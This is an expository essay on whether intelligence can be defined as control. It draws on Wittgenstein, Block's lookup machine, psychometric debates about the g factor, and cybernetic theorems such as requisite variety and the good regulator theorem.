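In the 1930s, Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished between a criterion and a symptom. In his example, medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus is the criterion for angina, so saying that a patient with the bacillus has angina just applies the definition. An inflamed throat is a symptom, which doctors have learned from experience to associate with the disease. "Everyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis, and one person whose throat is inflamed only from shouting could refute it.

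If control is the criterion of intelligence, then "intelligent people usually control more" is true by definition and needs no investigation. But psychologists do investigate it, and their results could have come out the other way, so they are treating control as a symptom of intelligence.

Wittgenstein did not think that everyday words come with strict rules. Doctors often use the name of a disease without deciding which signs are criteria for it, and they may later treat a symptom as a criterion because it is convenient. Legg and Hutter are free to make success across environments a criterion of intelligence in the same way. But calling an agent intelligent in their sense does not yet settle whether it is intelligent in the older, looser sense.

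Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained in the 1970s how a sign can help settle what a word refers to without defining the word. People first picked out gold by its colour and weight. Fool's gold has a similar colour but isn't gold, because it is a different substance from most of what people had been calling gold. Block applies the point to intelligence. We might teach a child the word "clever" by pointing to people who mend engines and talk their way out of trouble, all of whom are controlling something. The word could still refer to whatever in those people makes them good at controlling things.

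Pointing at examples can define a word only if the examples have something in common for the word to refer to. Gold meets this condition because everything we call gold has the same kind of atom in it. If people who are good at getting their way succeed for a dozen unrelated reasons, pointing at them doesn't pick out any one quality.

### A machine that looks up what to do

The minister and the heir succeed with outside help. Block describes a machine that needs no help once it is running, and he argues that it still has no intelligence. His example uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. The number of conversations people could type in that time is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation in which the second party's replies make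 sense, perhaps by asking each time what his Aunt Bertha would say.

The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any good pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the list.

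He extends the example from talking to acting. If a robot's senses work in small fixed steps, as a digital camera does, the robot can receive only a finite number of input sequences in a given time. In principle, programmers could list a suitable movement for each sequence. The robot could then run Ines's factory as well as Ines does, even during breakdowns and floods, without working anything out.

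Block gives a smaller example that anyone could try. Jones uses a trick he read about in a comic book to play two chess grandmasters at once. He moves first against one and second against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is sure to win one game or draw both.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to build. By Block's rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, reports a similar objection from Alan Turing, whose remarks in a 1952 radio broadcast suggest that nobody could build such a machine, and that if they did, it would take years to reply. Block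 answers that a claim about what a word means has to hold in every possible case, including impractical ones. That seems right, but nobody will ever meet this machine, so it gives us little reason to doubt that a stranger who talks sense is intelligent.

Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the problem with the machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. If so, the example wouldn't show that two agents could behave alike and differ in intelligence. Block denies that he is prejudiced in favour of minds like ours, and says that Martians who thought quite differently from us could be just as intelligent. He rules out only one way of producing the right behaviour, repeating what someone else has already worked out.

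Behaviour can be evidence of intelligence even if it can't define it. *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (Moor, 2001) justifies the Turing test on this basis, as an inductive test rather than an operational definition. The argument goes back to *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (Moor, 1976). I can't see another person's thoughts, but I conclude that she thinks because that is part of my best explanation of what she does. A machine's behaviour could support the same conclusion. Because the conclusion rests on evidence, we can withdraw it. If we opened up the robot in Ines's factory and found only a list, we would stop calling it clever, but we could still say that it had run the factory well.

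Proudfoot objects that, on this view, we learn from the test only that intelligence is some property that success indicates. This is a fair objection to the view as an account of intelligence, and it applies to control as well, because we can know that control is evidence of intelligence without knowing what intelligence is.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, argues that Turing thought of intelligence as we might think of colour. Something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and in her version of Turing's test a machine is intelligent if it appears so to an average judge in an unrestricted game. Turing wrote in 1948 that two people could disagree about whether an object was intelligent because one had found out the rules of its behaviour. If this is right, intelligence depends partly on the observer, so it can't consist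 of control alone. How much the observer knows would also matter a good deal. For example, an onlooker who thought Ines cleverer than Tom would probably change his mind on seeing the two budgets.

### Can the definition be repaired?

Someone who defines intelligence as control can reply that the counterexamples apply only to a crude version of the definition. Three amendments seem the most promising: counting what an agent can do rather than what it has done, requiring success in many environments, and comparing only agents with equal resources. The table shows which cases each amendment deals with on its own.

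| Case | Count ability, not results | Require many environments | Hold resources equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, or Stalin | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Heir | Remains | Removed only where his money is worthless | Removed |
| Thermostat | Remains | Removed | Remains |
| Prisoner | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Paralysed scientist | Removed | Remains, unless her body is part of the environment | Removed, if her body is a resource |
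| Block's robot | Remains | Remains | Removed in practice, if memory is a resource |

Defining intelligence as the ability to control the environment helps with the prisoner and the scientist, because people can have abilities they are unable to use. Block describes such a capacity by saying what someone would do if certain internal conditions held, such as having working muscles or wanting to succeed. A paralysed scientist would do very well if her muscles worked. But we then have to say which conditions we may change. Most of us would also do very well if our brains worked better, and that doesn't make us geniuses. To allow better muscles but not better brains, we need some idea of which parts of a person her intelligence depends on, and the definition was supposed to give us that.

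Changing the definition from control to the ability to control does not solve the problem with Stalin's case. He was able to have a canal dug, whether or not he gave the order. If we reply that he was able to do so only because of his position, we have started to compare people as if they had equal resources.

Requiring control in many environments deals with Stalin more directly. In Buenos Aires in 1935, with no papers and no Spanish, he would lose most of his control. A thermostat fails outside heating systems. The heir is harder to exclude, because money works nearly everywhere people go, and his control disappears only if we include places like a desert island. So, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, the result depends on how much weight we give to environments that people rarely meet. The paralysed scientist has the opposite problem, because her body limits her control in every environment.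 The requirement also fails to exclude Block's robot, which he designed to do well in every situation a person could face.

Holding resources equal is the most powerful of the three. For Ines and Tom, it means giving them the same budget. The thermostat is still a counterexample, because it can control temperature better than a person with the same heater and thermometer, so we also need to test agents on more than one task. The shared resources must also be large enough for intelligence to affect control. Two prisoners in identical cells will have equally little control, however much they differ in intelligence.

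What counts as a resource is less clear. Money and official position clearly do, and knowledge arguably does. Suppose we equalise all of these, along with health, motivation and luck. If one manager still does better than the other, the difference is presumably in how well they think. We have then used control to find intelligence by ruling out the other causes of control one at a time, much as people used colour to find gold. This is a good method, but in using it we treat intelligence as one cause of control.

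Together, the three amendments define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments with a given set of resources. Stalin, the heir, the thermostat and the prisoner are no longer counterexamples, and neither is the scientist if we treat her body as a resource. Only the robot remains a counterexample, and a limit on memory would rule it out in practice. Block considers a similar proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. He replies that if the definition requires an agent to avoid the explosion entirely, people may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some efficient version of his machine may qualify too.

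That second possibility seems unlikely for a robot that has to run a factory for a year. But Block's stronger point is that the limit is a condition on how the agent works inside. Two robots could run the factory equally well and control exactly the same things, one by reasoning and the other by looking up its actions in a list, and the amended definition would call only the first intelligent.

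## Does general intelligence cause test performance or summarise it?

The claim that intelligence causes control assumes that intelligence can have effects. Some numbers that describe a person only summarise performance. A decathlete's strength, for example, helps her throw the javelin further, while her points total only records the result. The general factor, *g*, describes how people differ across many mental tests. Psychologists disagree about whether it reflects a cause of test performance, like the decathlete's strength, or only summarises performance, like her points total.

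### Reflective and formative models

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe two ways of connecting a latent variable with its indicators. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the scores. One of their examples is a questionnaire about dominance, with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". Dominant people tend to agree because they are dominant, and nobody becomes dominant by ticking the box. The usual model of intelligence has the same form:

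score = loading × *g* + remainder

Here the score and *g* are both measured in standard deviations from the average. If a test has a loading of 0.8, people who are one standard deviation above average in *g* will typically score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the test. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, such as a skill used only on this test or a bad night's sleep.

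In a formative model, the scores make up the variable. Sociologists build socioeconomic status this way from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's status, but it would be strange to say that the rise in status caused the pay rise. Such a variable may be useful, for instance in predicting health, without existing apart from its components.

Borsboom (2006) makes a similar point about principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many scores to a few weighted totals. Each total comes from the scores, much as an exam result comes from the marks for each question, so it can't have caused the scores.

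Psychologists mostly use reflective models, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that this commits them to treating the latent variable as real. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and a psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. She can also calculate the chance that she has ranked them wrongly, which makes sense only if a correct ranking exists. This argument shows what users of the model assume, but not whether the assumption is true.

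The same three psychologists, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), applied this to test validity in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough. For example, children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary because learning words doesn't make feet grow.

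McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* that a supposed measure can fail either because the attribute exists but doesn't affect the device, or because the attribute doesn't exist. If *g* is only a summary, an intelligence test can't be a valid measure of it in this causal sense. Parts of the test might still be valid measures of memory or vocabulary, and the total score might still predict who will do well at school.

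### The same correlations without a common cause

If three tests, A, B and C, have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on *g* and share nothing else, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. This is 0.56 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.42 for B and C.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson found another way to get such a pattern. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) report in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* that he had realised as early as 1914 that the test data did not require a general factor. In his model, the mind contains many elementary processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them.

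Suppose there are 10,000 uncorrelated processes, and the strength of each varies from person to person with a variance of 1. Test A uses a random 64 per cent of them, test B a random 49 per cent and test C a random 36 per cent. A person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the processes it uses. Because the processes are uncorrelated, their variances add, so scores on A have a variance of 6,400 and a standard deviation of 80. The standard deviations for B and C are 70 and 60.

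A and B will share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 processes. Their correlation is that number divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

| Tests | With a common cause | Processes shared | With random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3,136 | 3,136 / (80 × 70) = 0.56 |
| A and C | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2,304 | 2,304 / (80 × 60) = 0.48 |
| B and C | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1,764 | 1,764 / (70 × 60) = 0.42 |

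In general, if two tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the processes, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). The two columns agree because the percentages in the example are the squares of the loadings.

The sum of a person's 10,000 processes correlates at 0.8 with test A, 0.7 with B and 0.6 with C, just as *g* would. But this sum is only a summary, like the decathlete's points. *Measuring mental capacity* finds that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

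More correlations between tests won't settle whether general intelligence causes test performance or summarises it, because any table of entirely positive correlations yields a general factor. Kovacs and Conway (2016) stress in *Process Overlap Theory* that this is a mathematical necessity. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online note, suggests looking beyond correlations. If one common factor underlies three tests, people's expected scores must all lie on a straight line in three-dimensional space, whereas with thousands of processes they could lie anywhere. Real scores include noise that blurs the line, so the note offers this only as an idea for a test.

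Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson merely restated the theory he was attacking. Thomson wrote that the laws of probability alone would produce Spearman's pattern. Tredoux replies that the pattern comes from the percentages, which Thomson assumed, and that any process able to help with any test is already a small piece of general ability. He also asks how a mind could set thousands of independent processes to work on a problem without all of them tackling the same part of it.

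Tredoux is right that chance alone doesn't produce the correlations, but his objection doesn't remove the difference in causes. In Thomson's model, strengthening one process doesn't affect the other 9,999, and no single quantity determines how strong they all are.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of *g*, raised three empirical objections. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem nearly the same task but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability while sparing others, which is hard to explain if every ability draws on processes from all over the mind.

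### Abilities that help one another to grow

In the mutualism model, unlike in Thomson's, the processes affect one another, and the correlations develop during childhood. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues introduce the idea in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* with an analogy to lakes. Suppose the lakes with the clearest water in a district also have the most fish and the most kinds of plant. We could extract a general factor of lake quality, but an ecologist wouldn't look for a single substance behind it, because the features affect one another. For example, clear water helps plants, and plants shelter fish.

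They apply the same reasoning to the mind. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies help her to use her memory more efficiently. For each ability xᵢ, growth follows the equation

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left-hand side is how fast ability i is growing, and aᵢ sets the pace of that growth. Without help from other abilities, growth slows as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, a limit set by things like the speed and size of the neural systems involved. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum adds up the help from all the other abilities.

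In the main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each have sixteen abilities. The limits average 3 and are independent of one another, so having a high limit for memory says nothing about a person's limit for language. Every Mᵢⱼ is 0.05. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05 × (sum of the other fifteen abilities)

Someone whose limits are all 3 ends up with every ability at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. When van der Maas and colleagues correlated the final abilities across the 1,000 people, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a model with a single general factor fitted them well. When they set every Mᵢⱼ to zero, the correlations disappeared.

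A person in this simulation can have a high overall score because she has an exceptionally high limit for memory or language, or because none of her limits is low. People with the same overall score may have nothing in particular in common. The model also fits the finding that test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at eighteen, because its final levels don't depend on its starting levels.

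The simulation shows that mutual help is enough to produce a general factor. It is much weaker evidence that children's minds work this way, because another run without mutual help but with correlated limits produced nearly the same correlations. Psychologists also don't agree on what the basic abilities in the equation are.

### Overlapping processes and repertoires

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory returns to the idea that tests share processes, but with fewer and more specific ones. They propose that mental tests use both executive processes, known mainly from research on how people hold information in mind while using it, and processes for particular subject areas, such as words or shapes. Different tests use the executive processes more often than the subject-area ones because executive processes are useful for almost everything.

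A simplified example shows how this produces both a general factor and clusters of similar tests. Suppose each score is the sum of four independent, equally important processes. Two vocabulary tests share three of their four processes, two executive and one verbal, so they correlate at 0.75. A vocabulary test and a test of mentally rotating shapes share only the two executive processes, so they correlate at 0.5. Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe the theory's account of clustering in much the same way.

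Kovacs and Conway have also simulated scores from their full model, which includes no single general ability, and they report that a general-factor model fits those scores. In a later paper (2019), they conclude that IQ is a formative index of specific abilities. This view may be closer than it sounds to the view that test scores have a common cause. If nearly every test needs the same few executive processes, a believer in *g* could say that those processes are what she meant by *g*. One reply to their theory is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

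The American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys avoided hidden causes by defining intelligence as behaviour. *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist* (Humphreys, 1994) defines it as the size of a person's intellectual repertoire at a particular time, or roughly how many intellectual things the person can do. Humphreys left it to a consensus of researchers to decide which things count as intellectual. He thought this kept the definition from being circular, but Flynn (1994) still called it circular.

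Jensen (1994), in *Humphreys's "Behavioral Repertoire" an Epiphenomenon of g*, treats the repertoire as a by-product of *g*, so that some people can do more because they have more *g*. Stephen Ceci's reply, *Education, Achievement, and General Intelligence* (1994), is subtitled "What Ever Happened to the Psycho in Psychometrics?" That question is worth asking of any definition of intelligence by repertoire. Two pupils may know the same 20,000 words, one because she remembers nearly everything she hears and the other because she reads all day. We can't infer from the size of their repertoires how either of them acquired it.

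### Differences between people and processes within a person

Even if the reflective model is right, it may not describe what happens in anyone's head. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein reaching the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on an intelligence test. He looks at the numbers, holds them in mind, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence plays no part in it.

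Their explanation is that *g* comes from comparing people, at a single time, on tests they have all taken. Within that comparison Einstein's *g* is a constant, and something that doesn't vary can't explain variation. "Einstein scored higher than John because he is more intelligent" may be true as a claim about the difference between them, but it doesn't follow that a quantity inside Einstein produces his answers. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*.

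The scale that compares people's heights also describes a change in one person. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that a scale of intelligence does both. In simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues, different people's scores followed different patterns over time, some with one underlying factor and others with several. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the whole group's scores at a single moment.

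Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within each person. Borsboom (2015) disagreed in *What is causal about individual differences?* and defended a reading that concerns only differences between people.

The Einstein example proves less than it seems to. We could describe a car journey turn by turn without mentioning horsepower, even though horsepower affects how quickly the car climbs hills. Jensen thought of *g* in this way. He denied that it was a mental process and suggested that it reflects the speed of all mental processes. That would be a real cause within each person, but researchers have yet to find one big enough to account for *g*. Kovacs and Conway describe the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, as a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in *g*.

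### What happens when something changes

Researchers can't tell these models apart using correlations, but they might be able to with an intervention. Suppose a training course raises people's scores on test A by one standard deviation. The expected rise in their scores on test B depends on what the course changed.

| What the training changes | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| *g* itself | 1 | 0.88 |
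| Every process that A uses, equally | 1 | 0.56 |
| The limit of one ability in the mutualism simulation | 1 | 0.17 |
| A skill that only A needs | 1 | 0 |

The top row follows from the loadings. To raise A by 1, *g* must rise by 1/0.8 = 1.25, which raises B by 0.7 × 1.25, or about 0.88. In Thomson's model, B gains only through the processes it shares with A, so its gain equals the correlation. In the mutualism row, A and B stand for two of the sixteen abilities, and B's gain appears only after growth has settled again.

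The digit training that Gignac and Szodorai describe fits the bottom row, because it didn't improve people's memory for letters. This sort of practice therefore doesn't raise *g*, but *g* could still exist, because all of the models allow for skills that only one test needs.

Studies of schooling face a further problem, since children who do well on tests also tend to stay at school longer. Researchers can get round this by comparing pupils who had to stay an extra year because of a reform with pupils who were just too old for it. Suppose the extra year raises the average over tests A, B and C by 0.14 standard deviations. The separate gains might be 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, which is what a rise of 0.2 in *g* would produce. Or A might gain 0.42 and the others nothing, perhaps because A is a vocabulary test and the pupils read more. The average gain is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from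 a gain in IQ points alone whether school made the pupils more intelligent or taught them what was on one of the tests.

In the mutualism model, an early gain fades unless it changes the limits on abilities or the links between them, because the final levels don't depend on the starting levels.

The largest real change in scores is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ from one generation to the next. Kovacs and Conway give gains of up to 15 points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, but only 2 or 3 points over half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If *g* had risen, all the scores should have gone up in rough proportion to how strongly each test correlates with *g*. Defenders of *g* can reply that the rise was in more specific abilities, and some have argued that it has nothing to do with *g*. Either way, overall scores rose a good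 deal without the proportional gains expected from a change in a single common cause.

Brain damage, a harsher intervention, can impair a person's spatial abilities and leave the verbal ones intact, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this couldn't happen if people used the same ability for both. Their argument is convincing against the idea that test performance depends on a single ability alone. It is weaker if each test needs both *g* and a special skill, because losing the special skill would be enough to lower one score and not the other. Jensen and Eysenck used much the same evidence against Thomson, so it seems to count most against the extreme versions of both theories.

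### What "intelligence causes control" could mean

If the reflective model is right, the claim can be taken literally. Among managers with equal budgets, those with more *g* will tend to run their factories better, and anything that raised *g* would help them buy parts, plan shifts and mend machines.

In Thomson's model, the claim is shorthand for many small causes. Strengthening a process helps a manager only with jobs that use it, and two managers with the same total may be good at different things. In process overlap theory, a few of the causes affect nearly every job. A manager who keeps losing track of her goal will have trouble with parts, shifts and machines. Learning a thousand new words may raise her IQ score without helping her run the factory any better.

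Under mutualism, it is a claim about a person's history. A good memory at six may lead to better reading at ten and better planning at thirty, and it is the planning that keeps the factory going. Her overall score at thirty is a summary of the abilities she has developed.

Humphreys's definition needs the most care. If researchers count working out why a machine has jammed as part of the intellectual repertoire, people with large repertoires will control machines better partly because the definition already includes some of that control.

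These are mainly claims about why some managers control more than others. But "Ines kept the factory running because she is intelligent" is a claim about one person, and to support it we would have to trace what she did. Perhaps she noticed that a bearing was running hot, remembered an earlier breakdown, and worked out that a new part would arrive too late unless she ordered it that day. We could then test one of those steps, for example by taking away her notes on past breakdowns and seeing whether she still ordered the part in time.

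## What does successful control reveal about the controller?

To explain how Ines kept the factory running, we could read her notes and ask her what she was thinking. With an animal or a machine, an observer may have only the outcomes, such as a steady temperature or a year of targets met. Mathematicians and engineers have worked out some of what a controller must have to succeed. We can use their findings to draw conclusions about what the controller can do, sense and predict, but these conclusions are weaker than people often suppose.

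### Enough responses

The British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby summed up his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as "only variety can destroy variety". Variety means the number of different possibilities.

Suppose a bottling machine can go wrong in twelve ways and its operator has three possible responses. Suppose also that any one response, applied to different faults, gives different results. Each response can then bring only one fault to any particular result, so at most three of the twelve faults can end the same way. At least 12/3 = 4 different results remain. In general,

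number of results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The operator needs twelve responses, one for each fault, to get the same result every time, so if she does, we can infer that she has them. We can't infer how she chooses between them, since Block's lookup machine would also have many responses. The number of responses also depends on scope of action, as Tom found when he couldn't afford the spare part.

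The law of requisite variety holds only when different disturbances would otherwise lead to different results. Thick walls keep a cellar at nearly the same temperature in any weather without making any response. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* raises a similar objection using a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology". The inequality follows from counting alone, but we have to examine a particular machine or animal to find out whether the law's condition holds.

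### Must a good regulator be a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) states its main claim in its title. Conant and Ashby thought this meant that a brain that keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

They measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the results, which is the uncertainty about which result will occur:

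H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each result. Four equally likely results have an entropy of 2 bits, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as possible.

Suppose an oven is equally likely to start too hot or too cold. When it is too hot, the operator always opens a vent, which brings it to the right temperature. When it is too cold, he turns up the burner half the time, which also corrects it, and otherwise does nothing. The oven ends up at the right temperature 75 per cent of the time and too cold 25 per cent, so the entropy of its final state is about 0.81 bits. If he turned up the burner every time it was too cold, the entropy would fall to zero.

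The proof generalises this example. If a regulator's responses to one state lead to different results, it can always lower the entropy by favouring whichever result is more common overall. An optimal regulator must therefore get a single result from each state. If several responses would produce that result, it can use just one of them. The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model.

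That is a very weak sense of "model". If the oven stays at the right temperature as long as nobody opens the door, the rule "leave the door shut" assigns a response to every state and so counts as a model of the oven. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators may not be models even in this sense, although they call those regulators "unnecessarily complex". Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success in the ordinary sense, because if an operator burned every loaf, the entropy of the outcomes would also be zero.

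*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the theorem's proof assumes the regulator already knows the state of the system. People building a model usually have to work out the state from incomplete information, and the proof doesn't show that a good regulator does this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings.

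Wentworth also describes conditions under which a controller would need a model. Suppose a manager inspects a machine on Friday and leaves herself the shortest useful note. On Monday an order arrives, and she has to accept or refuse it using only the order and the note. The inspection may have left her 90 per cent confident that the machine will last the week, or only 50 per cent. If she would accept every order at either level of confidence, the note can be blank. If some order is worth accepting only when she is at least 70 per cent confident, the note has to distinguish 90 from 50. If the possible orders cover every level of confidence, the note has to record the probability itself.

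In the general version, a controller must store exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports if it makes the best possible decisions, stores as little information as it can, and may face a wide enough range of later tasks. Few real controllers meet either of the first two conditions, so the result doesn't prove that any particular animal or machine has a model. But it explains why a model is more useful to an agent that doesn't know what it will have to do next.

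### How much must a controller sense?

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask how much a controller needs to know about a system in order to reduce its entropy. They point out that control requires more than low entropy, but a controller that can't reduce uncertainty can't reliably bring about a chosen state. Their result is

reduction with sensing ≤ best reduction without sensing + information sensed

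The information sensed is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's actions. Each sensed bit can therefore improve on the best blind control by at most one bit.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a two-state system, and a dial with four positions works the same way. Suppose the dial is equally likely to be at 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its entropy is 2 bits. The controller can leave it alone or turn it by one, two or three places, with 3 followed by 0. Each of these actions takes different starting positions to different final positions.

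| Information sensed | What the controller does | Possible final positions | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Turns the dial by any fixed amount | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 bits |
| 1 bit: whether the dial is at 2 or 3 | Turns it two places if so, and otherwise leaves it | 0, 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 bits: the exact position | Turns it to 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Turning the dial by a random amount doesn't help a blind controller either. If the dial ends at 0 every time, we can conclude that the controller sensed both bits. But if it also had a button that reset the dial to 0 from anywhere, it could remove both bits of entropy without sensing anything, and we couldn't infer from the same performance what it had sensed.

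*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs block sound without responding to it. The headphones detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave that cancels it, so their internal state has to carry information about the sound.

The bound limits how much a sensed bit can achieve, but a bit often achieves less. In another of the post's examples, a computer picks one of 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player enters a string. If they match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who knows nothing about the computer's string can reduce the entropy of the output from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who knows the first digit can reduce it only to 4.85, while one who knows all five can reduce it to zero. A player who knows all five but always enters the opposite string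 doesn't reduce the entropy at all.

To infer how much a controller sensed, we have to subtract the largest reduction a blind controller could achieve with any starting probabilities, because sensing changes which possibilities are still open. In the string game, that reduction is 1 bit, which occurs if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111 and the player enters 11111. So if a player facing all 32 strings always gets 00000, a reduction of 5 bits, the theorem guarantees only that she had at least 4 bits of information.

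*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains that the bound applies to a single action, so a thermostat that senses one bit at a time, whether the room is too cold, can keep it comfortable for years. But if a system is so unstable that every available action at least doubles the uncertainty about it at each step, a controller must sense at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

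A controller can sense something without modelling it. The controller that senses one bit about the dial could be a switch wired to a motor, with no way to predict what a different turn would do.

### The Watt governor and the cow

A steam engine speeds up when its load gets lighter and slows down when it gets heavier. In the late 1780s James Watt began fitting his engines with a governor to keep their speed steady. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the linkage opens the valve.

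A centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady without measuring the speed, comparing it with a target or calculating how far to turn the valve, though an engineer could build a device that did all three. The height of the governor's spinning balls carries information about the speed, and each height gives one valve position, so the governor is even a model in Conant and Ashby's weak sense. Nobody would say that it thinks, though its success may be evidence of its designers' intelligence.

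Conant and Ashby call this sort of control primitive because it responds only after an error has begun. A simple governor also doesn't fully correct the error. Under a heavier load the valve must stay further open, so the balls must stay lower, and the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

A cow does better when it regulates its temperature. If its blood cools, its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But when researchers drive icy air past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its skin detects the cold before its blood cools. The cow doesn't need to work anything out to respond this way, even though the response looks like foresight. Natural selection could have produced the reflex over many generations of cold weather.

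Descriptions of a controller can suggest more thought than there is. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but the models they write down are simple dynamical systems.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show why an observer can always describe a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room is always between 19°C and 23°C while the heating is on, and between 20°C and 25°C while it is off. An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is in the first range while the heating is on and in the second while it is off. These beliefs are always true, and they change consistently with how the room behaves.

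Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to any regulator that keeps a system within an acceptable range. Even a doorstop qualifies, but because it has only one state, the observer must always attribute the same belief to it. A detective's beliefs about who committed the crime, by contrast, change with each clue. Because the theorem allows trivial models, finding that a regulator "has a model" tells us little until we know how the model depends on what happens inside the regulator. The attribution also depends on what the observer chooses to count as the regulator's goal.

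### Agents that can pursue many goals

We can infer more about an agent that is good at many jobs, especially jobs with several steps, than about a governor, which has only one. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent must have learned to predict its environment. Their result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to it, without learning explicit representations.

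The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. The agent has at least two possible actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent is a policy, a rule that gives one action for every combination of goal and past events.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem covers goals of up to n steps, where n is greater than 1. It assumes that the agent's failure rate, relative to the best possible agent, is at most δ. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

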